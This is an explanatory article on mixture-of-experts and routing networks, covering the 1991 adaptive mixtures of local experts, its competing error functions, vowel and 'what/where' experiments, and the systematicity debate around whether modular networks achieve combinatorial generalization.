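# Mixture-of-experts and routing networks: whether gated modules and learned routes yield combinatorial generalization

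## What are experts, gates and routes, and what is combinatorial generalization?

A mixture of experts consists of several small neural networks, called experts, and another network, called the gate, which decides how much weight each expert's output gets for a given input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) gave the design its standard form, and many of today's largest language models contain a version of it. A routing network is a later, related design in which a component called the router chooses, one at a time, the small networks that the input passes through. Researchers hoped that both designs would handle new combinations of familiar things, an ability called combinatorial generalization. For example, a person who can recognize red squares and green triangles can easily recognize a red triangle the first time they see one, and a network that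 kept colour and shape in separate parts might be able to do the same.

### How data flows through modules

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a monolithic network, every weight is used for every input. A module is a sub-network with its own weights that the system can use for one input and leave out for another.

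```
Mixture of experts

          +--> expert 1 --> 10   (x 0.5) --+
 input ---+--> expert 2 -->  4   (x 0.3) --+--> sum: 10.2
          +--> expert 3 --> 20   (x 0.2) --+
          |
          +--> gate: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2

Routing network

 input --> module 2 --> module 5 --> module 1 --> answer
           (the router picks a module at each step)
```

An expert is one of several parallel modules that receive the same input. The gate also receives this input and gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1. In the system of Jacobs and colleagues, the gate computes a score *x*ⱼ for each expert *j* and turns the scores into weights by the formula *p*ⱼ = exp(*x*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ), so an expert with a higher score gets a larger weight.

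In the lower half of the picture, the router picks module 2, uses that module's output to pick module 5, and then uses module 5's output to pick module 1. The sequence 2, 5, 1 is the input's route. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes this as choosing one model out of the very many that a single set of modules can form.

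Soft routing runs every module on each input and blends their outputs by weight, while hard routing runs only the chosen modules. Soft routing suits ordinary training methods because a small change in a gate weight makes a small change in the answer. Hard routing takes less computation, but its router is harder to train.

### Interference

Jacobs and colleagues originally used separate experts to reduce interference, an aim that had little to do with new combinations. Interference is the harm done when learning one subtask changes weights that another subtask needs. For example, a network might have a single weight *w* that multiplies its input. In one subtask the right answer is the input itself, so *w* should be 1, while in another it is the input with its sign reversed, so *w* should be −1. If training alternates between the two, each update undoes part of the last one, and *w* hovers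 around 0, where both answers are wrong. Two experts, with weights 1 and −1, solve the problem if the gate receives some cue about which subtask is at hand.

Conflicts in real networks are rarely this complete, but Jacobs and colleagues describe the same kind of result, with slow learning and poor performance on new cases. Sharing can also help, because when two subtasks need the same value for a weight, examples from both can train it. Rosenbaum and colleagues treat these two effects as a trade-off between transfer and interference. Removing all sharing removes the transfer along with the interference, and that loss is serious for new combinations.

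### A grid with two missing cells

Suppose a system receives a picture of one coloured shape and must answer with the sum of the colour's value and the shape's value. Red is worth 10, green 20 and blue 30; a square is worth 1, a circle 2 and a triangle 3. Training covers seven of the nine colour-shape pairs.

| | square | circle | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 11 | 12 | withheld (13) |
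| **green** | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| **blue** | 31 | withheld (32) | 33 |

Every colour and every shape occurs in training at least twice, and only the red triangle and the blue circle are missing. Combinatorial generalization, which many papers call compositional or systematic generalization, is correct performance on new combinations of parts seen in training. Here that means answering 13 and 32. A red circle in an unfamiliar position would be a weaker test, since training contained red circles, and a purple circle would test a different ability, since purple did not occur in training.

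The parts being combined can include abstract roles as well as visible properties. *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization* (2019) describes a test with three objects, one of which shares neither shape nor colour with the other two. The training set left out every example in which this odd object was green, so the missing combination was the colour green with the role of odd one out.

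Ordinary networks often do badly on such grids. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a standard image network on six of nine pairs. It was almost perfect on those six, but on the other three its accuracy at naming the digit in pictures of coloured digits fell by about 78 per cent. Accuracy on some other properties, such as the orientation of a shape, fell very little. With only three training pairs, drops of 60 to 80 per cent remained even after the network was given four times as many pictures of those pairs. Training on more of the possible pairs did help. Once training covered over three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90 per cent on most of the datasets. So a monolithic network can generalize in this way if the grid is nearly full, and a modular one is worthwhile only if it needs fewer combinations.

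Whether it does depends on how the modules divide the grid. If there are seven experts, one for each training pair, no two pairs share a weight, so they don't interfere with each other. But no expert has been trained on the red triangle, so the gate can only select experts trained on other pairs, such as the red-circle expert, which outputs 12, or the green-triangle expert, which outputs 23. A blend of the two might give the correct output, 13, but only by luck, because no training example adjusted the gate for the red triangle.

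Using three experts, one per colour, also fails, even though their specialties match a real feature of the data. The red expert trained only on squares and circles, and everything the system learned about triangles is in the weights of the green and blue experts.

If one module handles colour, another handles shape, and the system adds their outputs, the red triangle gets 10 + 3 = 13. Any system that adds a colour value to a shape value and fits the seven known pairs must give this answer, because the red triangle's value has to equal the red circle's minus the green circle's plus the green triangle's, or 12 − 22 + 23 = 13. Uselis and colleagues proved a related result for the internal representations of image networks. If each pair's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, two training pairs per value are enough to get all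 the others right.

Adding the two module outputs matters as much as dividing the task between the modules. If another flexible network computed the answer from those outputs instead, it could fit all seven training pairs and still output 99 for a red triangle.

### Selecting, blending and sequencing

A system can use its modules in three ways. It can select one module *k* and return its output, *f*ₖ(*x*). It can blend the outputs of several, returning Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*x*) with weights *p*ᵢ from the gate. Or it can apply them in sequence, feeding the output of one into the next, as in *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)).

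With selection, different inputs may go to different experts, so the whole system can do more than any one of them. But the answer to a particular input is always one expert's answer, so if no expert gives 13 for a red triangle, the system can't either. Blending can produce an answer that no expert gives. With gate weights of one half each, the colour module can learn to output 20 for red and the shape module 6 for a triangle, and the blend is 13. Sequencing can also produce functions that no single module computes. If one module doubles its input and another adds 3, then starting from 4, doubling first gives 11 and adding first gives 14. Two modules therefore yield two new functions, and longer chains yield many more.

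Jacobs and colleagues deliberately moved away from blending in their 1991 design, because in a blend each expert has to correct for what all the others do, and a change in one disturbs the rest. Their training rule rewards a single good expert per case. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) reports that after training, the gate nearly always gives one expert a weight near 1. The best way to reduce interference was thus close to pure selection, the one mode that cannot produce new combinations by assembling an answer from parts.

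*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives a good example of sequencing. Guaraní, a South American language, lacks the annotated sentences a network needs to learn to parse it, that is, to mark which word depends on which. Engineers can train a Guaraní module on plain text, and train a parsing module on annotated text in another language while holding that language's own module fixed underneath. They then replace the other language's module with the Guaraní one, and the chain can parse Guaraní without any parsing examples in it. People chose both the specialties and the route in this case, and the harder question is whether training can find them.

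### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The case for expecting something from modularity goes back to a dispute over connectionism, the view that neural networks are the right model of thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and they call this property systematicity. Someone who had memorized a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, since each entry is learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that real speakers have no such gaps because both sentences, and the thoughts behind them, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

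They argue that a network gives no such guarantee. One proposal they criticize represents the sentence with indivisible features such as "John-as-lover" and "the-girl-as-loved". Nothing connects "John-as-lover" to "John-as-loved", so a system could have either without the other. A model with one expert for red circles and another for green triangles has the same defect.

In reply, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that many connectionists were already building structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky's version, in its simplest form, amounts to a table with a row for each person and a column for each role. "John loves the girl" puts a 1 in the cells John/lover and girl/loved, while "the girl loves John" puts a 1 in girl/lover and John/loved. A network that only switched on a unit for John, one for the girl and one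 for loving would represent both sentences identically.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They accept that a network can implement a classical symbol-processing computer, but their argument, as written, would rule out structured meaning in any network, including one that implements such a computer. He traced the error to their main example, in which each concept has its own fixed node. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and that pattern can vary with the concept's position in the larger structure.

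That seems right, but it shows only that networks *can* have the needed structure, and leaves open whether training will produce it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that listed all four would behave perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four and never just three. Combinatorial generalization concerns only behaviour, while systematicity in the 1988 sense also requires an explanation of that behaviour.

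Even the behaviour is hard to establish. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network trained on a large number of small invented languages had met the challenge. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 test languages and found that 179 used a set of operations that had already occurred together in training, under other names. Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the network 100 new strings. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. Both results concern one small network, but the first is a warning for any test of this kind, because a combination that looks new may already have occurred in training.

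### From modules to new combinations

Shared modules offer the kind of explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. If one module handles "triangle" wherever it occurs, competence with red triangles comes along with competence at red circles and green triangles. *Modular meta-learning in abstract graph networks for combinatorial generalization* (2018) puts the hope in an old phrase of Wilhelm von Humboldt's about language, "making infinite use of finite means". The argument needs three things to happen:

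1. The modules specialize, so that each serves an identifiable subtask.
2. Their specialties match the real parts of the task.
3. The router picks the right set of modules for a combination it has never met.

Specialization can fail, as when a router sends nearly everything to one module (module collapse). It can also succeed without being useful, as with the seven experts for seven pairs. When the designer builds in the right division, the gain can be large. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks learned the height of a bell-shaped hill over a plane and were then tested on points outside the training region. The network with separate channels did well, and each channel had learned one of the simple functions that make up the hill's formula. The fully connected network did much worse outside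 the training region than inside it.

Having modules is not enough for combinatorial generalization. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), a monolithic network beat a plain modular one at learning sine waves. A modular network did classify unseen combinations of images, but a special procedure had matched each module to one component image before the main training.

In the two-module solution to the grid, both modules run every time, so the router has nothing to choose. If the work is split more finely, with a module for each of the three colours and each of the three shapes, the router must select exactly the "red" and "triangle" modules for a red triangle. Even if both modules work perfectly, the router may fail to select them, because it is also a trained network and its training on the same seven pairs never required it to select those two together.

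## How did the 1991 mixture of experts learn to divide a task?

Before 1991, engineers could build a good gated system if they knew the subtasks in advance and trained one module on each. Jacobs and colleagues wanted training to find the subtasks as well. They achieved this mainly by changing the error function, the quantity that training reduces.

### One module per speaker

Speech recognition provided an example with known subtasks. *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition* (Hampshire and Waibel, 1989) used recordings of the consonants *b*, *d* and *g* by six professional Japanese announcers, two women and four men. A network trained on a single speaker typically recognized 98.5 per cent of that speaker's consonants, but one network trained on all six recognized only 95.9 per cent.

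They therefore trained a separate module on each speaker. They then added a gate, which received the same speech and multiplied the modules' outputs by its own, and trained it on all six speakers together. In one version, the gate learned to identify the speaker, and the system's accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent. In another, the Meta-Pi network, the gate was given no information about who was speaking. Its weights changed only according to how well the whole system recognized the consonants, and accuracy was 98.4 per cent.

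This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the speaker modules, because the Meta-Pi network had 144,000 connections and the single network had 6,233. Hampshire and Waibel also trained three networks on all the speakers, each with a different error function, and added up their outputs. Together, these three networks had 18,700 connections and no speaker modules, yet they reached 97.1 per cent, about half of the Meta-Pi network's improvement over the single network.

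Even in the Meta-Pi network, the useful division of the task differed from the one the designers had planned. Hampshire and Waibel report in *The Meta-Pi Network* (1990) that the gate singled out one module for fewer than 30 per cent of utterances, and otherwise blended the modules of several speakers, often of the same sex. For one man, MHT, it never used his own module, which was accurate on his speech but poor on everyone else's. Blends of the other men's modules still recognized 99.8 per cent of his consonants.

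### Three error functions

Suppose the right answer to a training case is *d*, expert *i* outputs *o*ᵢ, and the gate gives that expert the weight *p*ᵢ. Jacobs and colleagues compare three ways to measure the error. If the answer is a list of numbers, the squared differences in these measures become squared distances.

| | formula | what it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **blended error** | (*d* − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*o*ᵢ)² | how far the weighted average of the outputs is from the right answer |
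| **expected error** | Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*d* − *o*ᵢ)² | the squared error to expect if the gate picks one expert at random, with probabilities *p*ᵢ |
| **mixture error** | −log Σᵢ *p*ᵢ exp(−½(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²) | how improbable the right answer is if each expert's output is the centre of a bell curve |

The difference is easiest to see in a single case. Say the right answer is 10, expert A outputs 9, expert B outputs 13, and the gate gives each a weight of 0.5. The experts are then at distances 1 and 3 from the target. Training shifts each output in the direction that lowers the error, with a strength given by the gradient (the rate at which the error changes with that output):

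| | push on A (output 9) | push on B (output 13) |
|---|---|---|
| **blended error** | 1, downwards | 1, downwards |
| **expected error** | 1, upwards | 3, downwards |
| **mixture error** | 0.98, upwards | 0.05, downwards |

### Why the blended error makes experts cooperate

The average of 9 and 13 is 11, which is 1 too high, so the blended error pushes both outputs down, even though A's is already too low. If training continued on this case alone with the gate fixed, the outputs would settle at 8 and 12. Their average is 10, so the blended error is zero, but neither expert is right and A is further off than when it started. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this situation in the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* and question whether anyone would want to move an expert away from the target.

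In the 1991 paper's terms, the experts cooperate, and the right output for A depends on B's output. If another training case changes B's output on this case from 12 to 14, A's output has to fall from 8 to 6 to keep the average at 10. Ramachandran (2017) derives this dependence in general in the course notes *Lecture 8*, where the gradient for one expert's weights contains the weights of all the others.

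This is the same interference that the system was meant to prevent. Hampshire and Waibel also blended outputs, but they avoided the problem because each module had learned its speaker separately. When all the experts learn at once, the blended error tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every case. An earlier system by Jacobs, Jordan and Andrew Barto kept the blended error and added penalties that favoured a single active expert. Jacobs and colleagues thought it simpler to replace the error function.

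### Why the other two make them compete

With the expected error, the push on expert *i* is 2*p*ᵢ(*d* − *o*ᵢ), which doesn't include any other expert's output. A's output therefore moves up towards 10 whatever B's output is. B can still affect the size of the push on A, because the gate's weights depend on how the experts compare, but not its direction. The paper describes the experts as competing because each has to produce the whole answer and the gate gives more weight to whichever does so best.

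The drawback is that, while the gate weights are equal, the expert furthest from the target moves the most. If each output moves a tenth of the way to a target of 10, A goes from 9 to 9.1 and B from 13 to 12.7. The outputs become more alike, and only the gate can separate the experts. Jacobs and colleagues found that the expected error worked in practice but the mixture error worked better.

The mixture error treats each answer as the result of two random steps. The gate picks an expert with probability *p*ᵢ, and the answer then falls somewhere near that expert's output, following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Once the right answer is known, one can work backwards and ask how probable it is that each expert produced it. This probability is the expert's responsibility:

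*h*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ exp(−½(*d* − *o*ᵢ)²) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ exp(−½(*d* − *o*ⱼ)²)

The exponential is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607 for A and exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 for B. The equal gate weights cancel, so A's responsibility is 0.607 / 0.618 ≈ 0.982 and B's is 0.018. The push on an expert is its responsibility times its distance from the target, or 0.982 × 1 ≈ 0.98 for A and 0.018 × 3 ≈ 0.05 for B. A moves to about 9.1, as before, while B stays almost exactly at 13 and remains available for other cases.

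The idea came from competitive learning, an older technique in which simple units compete for each case and only the winner adapts. *Maximum Likelihood Competitive Learning* (Nowlan, 1989) proposed a softer version in which every unit adapts in proportion to the probability that the case came from it. Each unit represented a fixed point. Jacobs and colleagues replaced the units with whole networks, whose outputs can vary with the input, and added a gate so that the probabilities could vary with the input too.

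Even with the mixture error, the worse expert can learn faster. For equal gate weights, the push at distance *r* is proportional to *r* exp(−½*r*²), which is largest at *r* = 1. If the experts are at distances 0.2 and 0.5, the pushes are about 0.11 and 0.24, so the worse one moves more. Jacobs and colleagues limit their claim that the better expert learns faster to cases where every expert is more than 1 away, which are most relevant early in training. The threshold depends on the width of the bell curves. Nowlan and Hinton used a width of 0.25, so in their system distances of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same responsibilities as 1 and 3 do here.

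### How the gate learns

The gate learns at the same time as the experts. With the expected error, training raises the gate's score for any expert whose squared error is below the weighted average. In the example, the squared errors are 1 and 9 and the average is 5, so A's score rises and B's falls. Jacobs and Jordan show in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that, with the mixture error, training changes each score in proportion to the expert's responsibility minus its current gate weight. This difference is 0.982 − 0.5 ≈ 0.48 for A and −0.48 for B. The responsibilities depend on the correct answer, but the gate sets its weights from the input alone. Moving the weights towards the responsibilities therefore trains the gate to predict which expert will do well.

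These two kinds of update reinforce each other. An expert that is slightly better than the others on some group of cases gets more responsibility for them, so it improves on them faster. The gate then gives it more weight on those cases, which raises its responsibility further.

Hinton and colleagues explain that the aim is to group cases by the relation between input and output, so that one simple model can capture each group. The inputs within a group need not be similar. In their example of financial data, the right prediction from the same figures can depend on the state of the economy. A gate can learn such a division only if its input contains some sign of that state. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) rates this method much better than clustering the inputs and assigning an expert to each cluster. But it also notes that the training is hard to spread over many computers,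 because each expert's share of the cases keeps changing as all the others learn.

Although the experts compete during training, Ramachandran points out that the finished system can still return the weighted average of their outputs, which minimizes expected squared error if the probabilities are right. When one expert's gate weight is close to 1, this average is close to that expert's output. Blending is also common in current systems, which, according to *Di-BM* (2026), typically run one or two experts out of many and add their outputs, weighted by the gate.

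### Four vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tested the mixture error on recordings of 75 men, women and children saying short words that begin with *h* and end with *d*. The inputs were the first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The system had to distinguish four vowels in two overlapping pairs, one of which was the vowels of "heed" and "hid".

Each expert could draw only one straight line through the plane of the two formants. One line can separate the vowels in one pair fairly well, but not all four vowels, so the task has a natural division. The comparison systems were ordinary networks with six or twelve hidden units (the nodes between input and output), which gave them roughly as many weights as the mixtures. All systems trained on the first 50 speakers until the average squared error fell to 0.08, and were tested on the other 25. The figures are averages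 over 25 runs.

| | training accuracy | test accuracy | epochs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 experts** | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| **8 experts** | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| **network, 6 hidden units** | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| **network, 12 hidden units** | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures needed about half as many epochs (passes through the training data). Adding experts made learning slightly faster, while adding hidden units made it slower. Every system reached the same accuracy, because small changes in the boundaries did not affect which examples were misclassified. The experiment is therefore evidence of faster learning, but not of better generalization.

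At the start of training, the gate weighted all experts equally, so every expert received errors from all four vowels and every expert's decision line moved towards the same compromise position. Then some experts began to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and the lines moved apart. In one run with eight experts, one expert learned to separate the "heed" and "hid" vowels. Two others moved to the best single line for the second pair, then moved apart to approximate a slightly curved boundary with two straight pieces.

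The gate gave the remaining five experts practically no weight on any case. In every run with four or eight experts, only two or three ended up in use. This did no harm here, because two or three lines are enough to separate these vowels. But the mixture error has no term that keeps experts in use, and an expert that falls behind on every kind of case gets almost no training signal to help it catch up. In a task that needed more experts, this could leave too few in use.

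A 2026 re-implementation, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, did not reproduce the speed advantage. Its mixture of four experts took 22 epochs on average to reach 90 per cent accuracy, while an ordinary network with the same number of weights took 12. However, the re-implementation updated the weights after every 32 examples, where the original updated them once per epoch, and it measured the time to reach a given accuracy instead of a given squared error. It attributes the discrepancy to using only two formants as input, in the belief that the original used a full sound spectrum, but the original also used two formants. The change in training method is the more likely explanation. If so, the twofold speed advantage is not a general property of mixtures. Two of the four experts again went unused, and the other two divided the vowels into front and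 back, by tongue position.

### Ten vowels, and what the gate received

Nowlan and Hinton used a harder task, with ten vowels from 75 speakers, and varied the information about the speaker. One kind was the speaker's category (man, woman or child), and another was the speaker's formant range, meaning the lowest and highest values of each formant across all of that person's recordings. In the mixtures, only the gate received this information and only the experts received the formants. The single network received both as input. Without speaker information, the gate also received the formants.

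Training used 65 speakers, and the test used the other ten. The errors are averages over 20 different choices of those ten.

| information besides the formants | mixture, test error | single network, test error |
|---|---|---|
| **none** | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| **category** | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| **formant range** | 12.8% | 16.2% |
| **category and formant range** | 6.2% | 16.1% |

Competition between experts is only one possible cause of the large gap between 6.2 and 16.1 per cent. Both systems received the same information, but the mixture sent the speaker's details to the gate and the formants to the experts. This arrangement builds in the knowledge that the kind of voice determines how to interpret the formants, which the single network had to learn.

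Nowlan and Hinton also trained the mixture and the single network differently. For the 6.2 per cent result, they first trained three experts with only the category going to the gate. They then copied these experts and trained the copies further with the formant range added. They did not do this with the single network, which has no separate parts to copy, but they tried various other techniques on it. Its error barely changed when it received both the category and the formant range instead of the range alone.

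The comparison without any speaker information is cleaner, because the gate, the experts and the single network all received the same two numbers. The mixture's advantage was still large, with 15.1 per cent error against 23.3. Most of this advantage came from fitting the training data better. When Nowlan and Hinton trained both systems on all 75 speakers, the errors on the training data were 13.9 and 21.8 per cent. The single network had therefore failed to learn its training speakers well, rather than memorizing them too closely.

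In this study too, many experts ended with negligible gate weights, so often less than half of a mixture's original weights were effectively used. Nowlan and Hinton think this pruning is one reason the mixtures did well on new speakers.

The experts' specialties depended heavily on the gate's input. When the gate received only formants, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. One expert always handled the four front vowels, while several experts shared the back vowels in ways that varied from run to run.

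In another version the gate received only the speaker's identity, and the experts divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert handled 84 per cent of the men and none of the children, and another handled 87 per cent of the children and none of the men. The women were spread over several experts, with the largest group, 43 per cent, going to a third expert. The identity code had a separate input for each person and nothing to mark two men as alike, so the categories must have come from how well each expert did on each speaker's vowels. Similarly, when Jacobs and Jordan trained a mixture to control a simulated robot arm, the gate received the identity of the load but not its mass, and different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy loads.

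In these examples, training found a real factor in the data without labels. But speech varies by both vowel and speaker, and the designer's choice of gate input determined which one the experts used to divide the task.

### New speakers, familiar combinations

Generalization in these vowel studies meant recognizing vowels from people who were not in the training data. In the version that took speaker identity as an input, that input was useless for a new person, so Nowlan and Hinton used one recording of each of three vowels to choose the best existing expert for that person. The chosen expert got only 6.4 per cent of the person's other 17 recordings wrong.

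The test did not require the system to handle any new combination of speaker type and vowel. The training speakers always included men, women and children, and their recordings covered all ten vowels. A child in the test group was new, but the system had already trained on other children saying the same words. In the grid of colours and shapes, this is like testing on a red circle in an unfamiliar position.

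A test of new combinations would have to remove every child's recording of one word, such as "heard", from the training data, while keeping the children's other nine words and the adults' recordings of "heard". An expert used only for children would then have no training examples of that vowel and would learn never to answer "heard". An expert used for both children and some women, as one was in the speaker-identity run, would at least be trained on the women's recordings of the word. A cleaner division between kinds of speaker would therefore make the result of this test worse.

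The Meta-Pi network came a little closer to reusing parts, because it recognized MHT's speech by combining modules trained on other men. But its gate had been trained on MHT's recordings, so those combinations were not new. Hampshire and Waibel hoped the same mechanism would let the network handle unknown speakers without further training, and they were still investigating this in 1990.

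## Did separating "what" from "where" show that modular networks generalize better?

Vision experiments from the same years look better suited than the vowel studies to testing new combinations, because every image pairs one of nine objects with one of nine positions. The primate brain identifies objects in one pathway and processes their locations in another. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) used small networks to test whether this division makes the two tasks easier to learn.

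### Nine objects in nine positions

Each image is a 5 × 5 grid of cells, a much simplified retina. An object is a pattern of five lit cells within a 3 × 3 block, and the block fits into the grid in nine positions, which gives 81 images. A plus sign and an X are patterns of this kind:

```
 plus, top left     plus, bottom right     X, top left

   . # . . .            . . . . .           # . # . .
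   # # # . .            . . . . .           . # . . .
   . # . . .            . . . # .           # . # . .
   . . . . .            . . # # #           . . . . .
   . . . . .            . . . # .           . . . . .
```

The "where" task is easier. An output unit for "top left" can add 1 for every lit cell inside the top-left block and subtract 1 for every lit cell outside it. A plus sign or an X in that block scores 5. In any other position, either shape has at least one cell outside the block, so it scores at most 3. A task that a weighted sum and a threshold can solve is called linearly separable, and it needs no hidden units.

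The "what" task has no such simple rule. The two plus signs above share no lit cells, yet they require the same answer. The centre cell of the grid does not help identify the pattern on its own, because every five-cell pattern lights it in five of the nine positions.

Rueckl and colleagues used a network with 25 inputs, 18 hidden units and 18 outputs. Nine outputs identified the object and nine gave its position. In the unsplit version, every hidden unit fed all the outputs. In the split versions, some hidden units fed only the "what" outputs and the others only the "where" outputs, so no hidden unit received conflicting corrections from the two tasks.

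Splitting the network helped only in some circumstances, and both parts needed enough hidden units. In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks* (Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi, 2000), the most successful split gave 14 hidden units to "what" and four to "where". It had fewer weights than the unsplit network (612 against 774) but did much better, so extra capacity can't explain the result.

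*Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties* (O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues, 1990) adopted the earlier study's measure of success, the error remaining after a fixed number of training trials. A low error means that a network learned its training images quickly, but it doesn't show whether the network can handle new ones.

### Letting experts compete for the tasks

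Rueckl and colleagues chose the splits by hand. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) used the same two tasks but let a gated system of experts learn the division. Jacobs and Jordan then repeated the experiment with the competitive error function.

In their version, the system gave one answer at a time, and an extra input called the task specifier indicated whether to give the object or its position. The three experts received both the image and the task specifier, while the gate received only the specifier. One expert had 36 hidden units, another had 18, and the third had none.

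The expert without hidden units always learned "where", and one of the larger experts always learned "what". Training could also have succeeded if one larger expert had learned both tasks, or if the two larger experts had learned one each.

This result is more informative than a division between identical experts would have been, because the simplest expert learned "where", a task that needed nothing more complex. Excluding connections from the task specifier, that expert had 225 weights, while the expert with 36 hidden units had 1,224. A large expert could also have learned "where", but it has enough weights to memorize images one by one. The small expert has to find a weighted sum that works for all the objects, and such a sum is more likely to work for an object it has not yet seen in that position. If matching an expert's structure to its task improves generalization, this is the most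 plausible reason.

The competition itself probably matches experts to tasks, since an expert that suits a task gains an early lead on it, and such leads reinforce themselves. *Discovering Structure-Function Relationships in a Competitive Modular Connectionist Architecture* reports the same tendency among experts with different receptive fields, the regions of the image their input units respond to. Experts with small, separate fields tended to win tasks about categories, such as whether one thing is above another, while those with large, overlapping fields tended to win tasks that required judging exact distances or recognizing a particular individual.

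However, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) found in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* that a modern mixture-of-experts model whose experts differed in structure did not form processing pathways without some further pressure.

The "what" and "where" system also had a good deal of help. Saunders, Kolen and colleagues (1992), in *Additive Modular Learning in Preemptrons*, objected that in the system of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto the task input in effect selects the expert in advance. The system needed some cue, since every image has two right answers and nothing in the image indicates which one is wanted. But the objection also applies to the later version, whose gate received only the task specifier and so could not have divided the images by object or by position, even if that had worked better. Training only had to determine which expert did which task,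 because the input already distinguished the two tasks.

### Six experts and a robot arm

The second experiment by Jacobs and Jordan left more to be learned in training. Control engineers often can't find one formula that steers a machine well under all conditions, so they use several simpler controllers and switch between them as conditions change, a method called gain scheduling. Jacobs and Jordan wanted a network to learn such a set of controllers for a simulated two-joint arm that had to follow a given path while carrying payloads of different masses.

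Six experts received the arm's current state and the desired acceleration, while the gate received only a label for the payload, such as A or B. Over ten epochs, the mixture's error in the joint angles fell significantly faster than a single multi-layer network's. The experts divided the payloads into light, medium and heavy, much as the vowel experts had grouped speakers from identity codes alone.

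Such a grouping could help with new combinations. Suppose that payloads A and B are both heavy, and that training includes A on every movement but B on only some of them. The gate learns from B's movements to use the expert for heavy payloads, which has already learned the missing movements from A. The system might then move B correctly along a path missing from B's training. Jacobs and Jordan report how quickly the error fell during training on one path, but they did not test withheld movements or payloads.

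### Bullinaria's replies

The speed advantage of split networks depends on the training rule. The evidence comes from simulated evolution, in which a program trains a population of randomly designed networks and breeds the next generation from those that learn best.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues used this method to search for the best split. Each of the 18 hidden units could serve "what", "where" or both, and each network learned its weights by ordinary training. After many generations the average network had 12.2 units for "what", 4.7 for "where" and only 1.1 for both, close to the best split that Rueckl and colleagues had found by hand.

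The networks failed when evolution also had to set their weights, with a total error of about 40, compared with nearly zero for trained networks. In seven of the ten runs, evolution gave more hidden units to the easier "where" task than to "what". Di Ferdinando and colleagues explain that selection in the early generations favored networks good at "where", and that evolution could not reassign their units later.

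Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, also obtained split networks with 18 hidden units when he trained with squared error, as Rueckl and colleagues had. With 36 hidden units, the outcome varied, sometimes when only the random seed changed. He then replaced squared error with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. The population then evolved to be completely unsplit and learned faster than the split one.

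*To Modularize or Not To Modularize?*, by Bullinaria, reports that the best designs learned much faster with cross-entropy than with squared error, needing on average about 20 passes through the images instead of about 38. Changing how the program scored the networks for breeding made little difference.

The explanation is that squared error barely corrects an output that is completely wrong, while cross-entropy corrects it strongly. An output unit turns its total input into a number *o* between 0 and 1. If the right answer is *t*, squared error pushes the total input by (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*), while cross-entropy pushes it by *t* − *o*. The factor *o*(1 − *o*) is close to zero when *o* is close to 0 or 1, even if the right answer is at the other extreme. When two tasks share hidden units, learning one can easily drive an output for the other to the wrong extreme, where squared error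 leaves it stuck.

Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, compared four rules on networks with 32 hidden units. Two of them are common repairs to squared error. One uses targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, and the other adds 0.1 to the factor *o*(1 − *o*). The pushes in this table are for an output that should be on:

| training rule | push at *o* = 0.5 | push at *o* = 0.01 | design that evolved | learning speed |
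|---|---|---|---|---|
| **squared error** | 0.125 | 0.010 | split | slowest |
| **squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9** | 0.100 | 0.009 | split | third |
| **squared error, 0.1 added to the factor** | 0.175 | 0.109 | unsplit | second |
| **cross-entropy** | 0.500 | 0.990 | unsplit | fastest |

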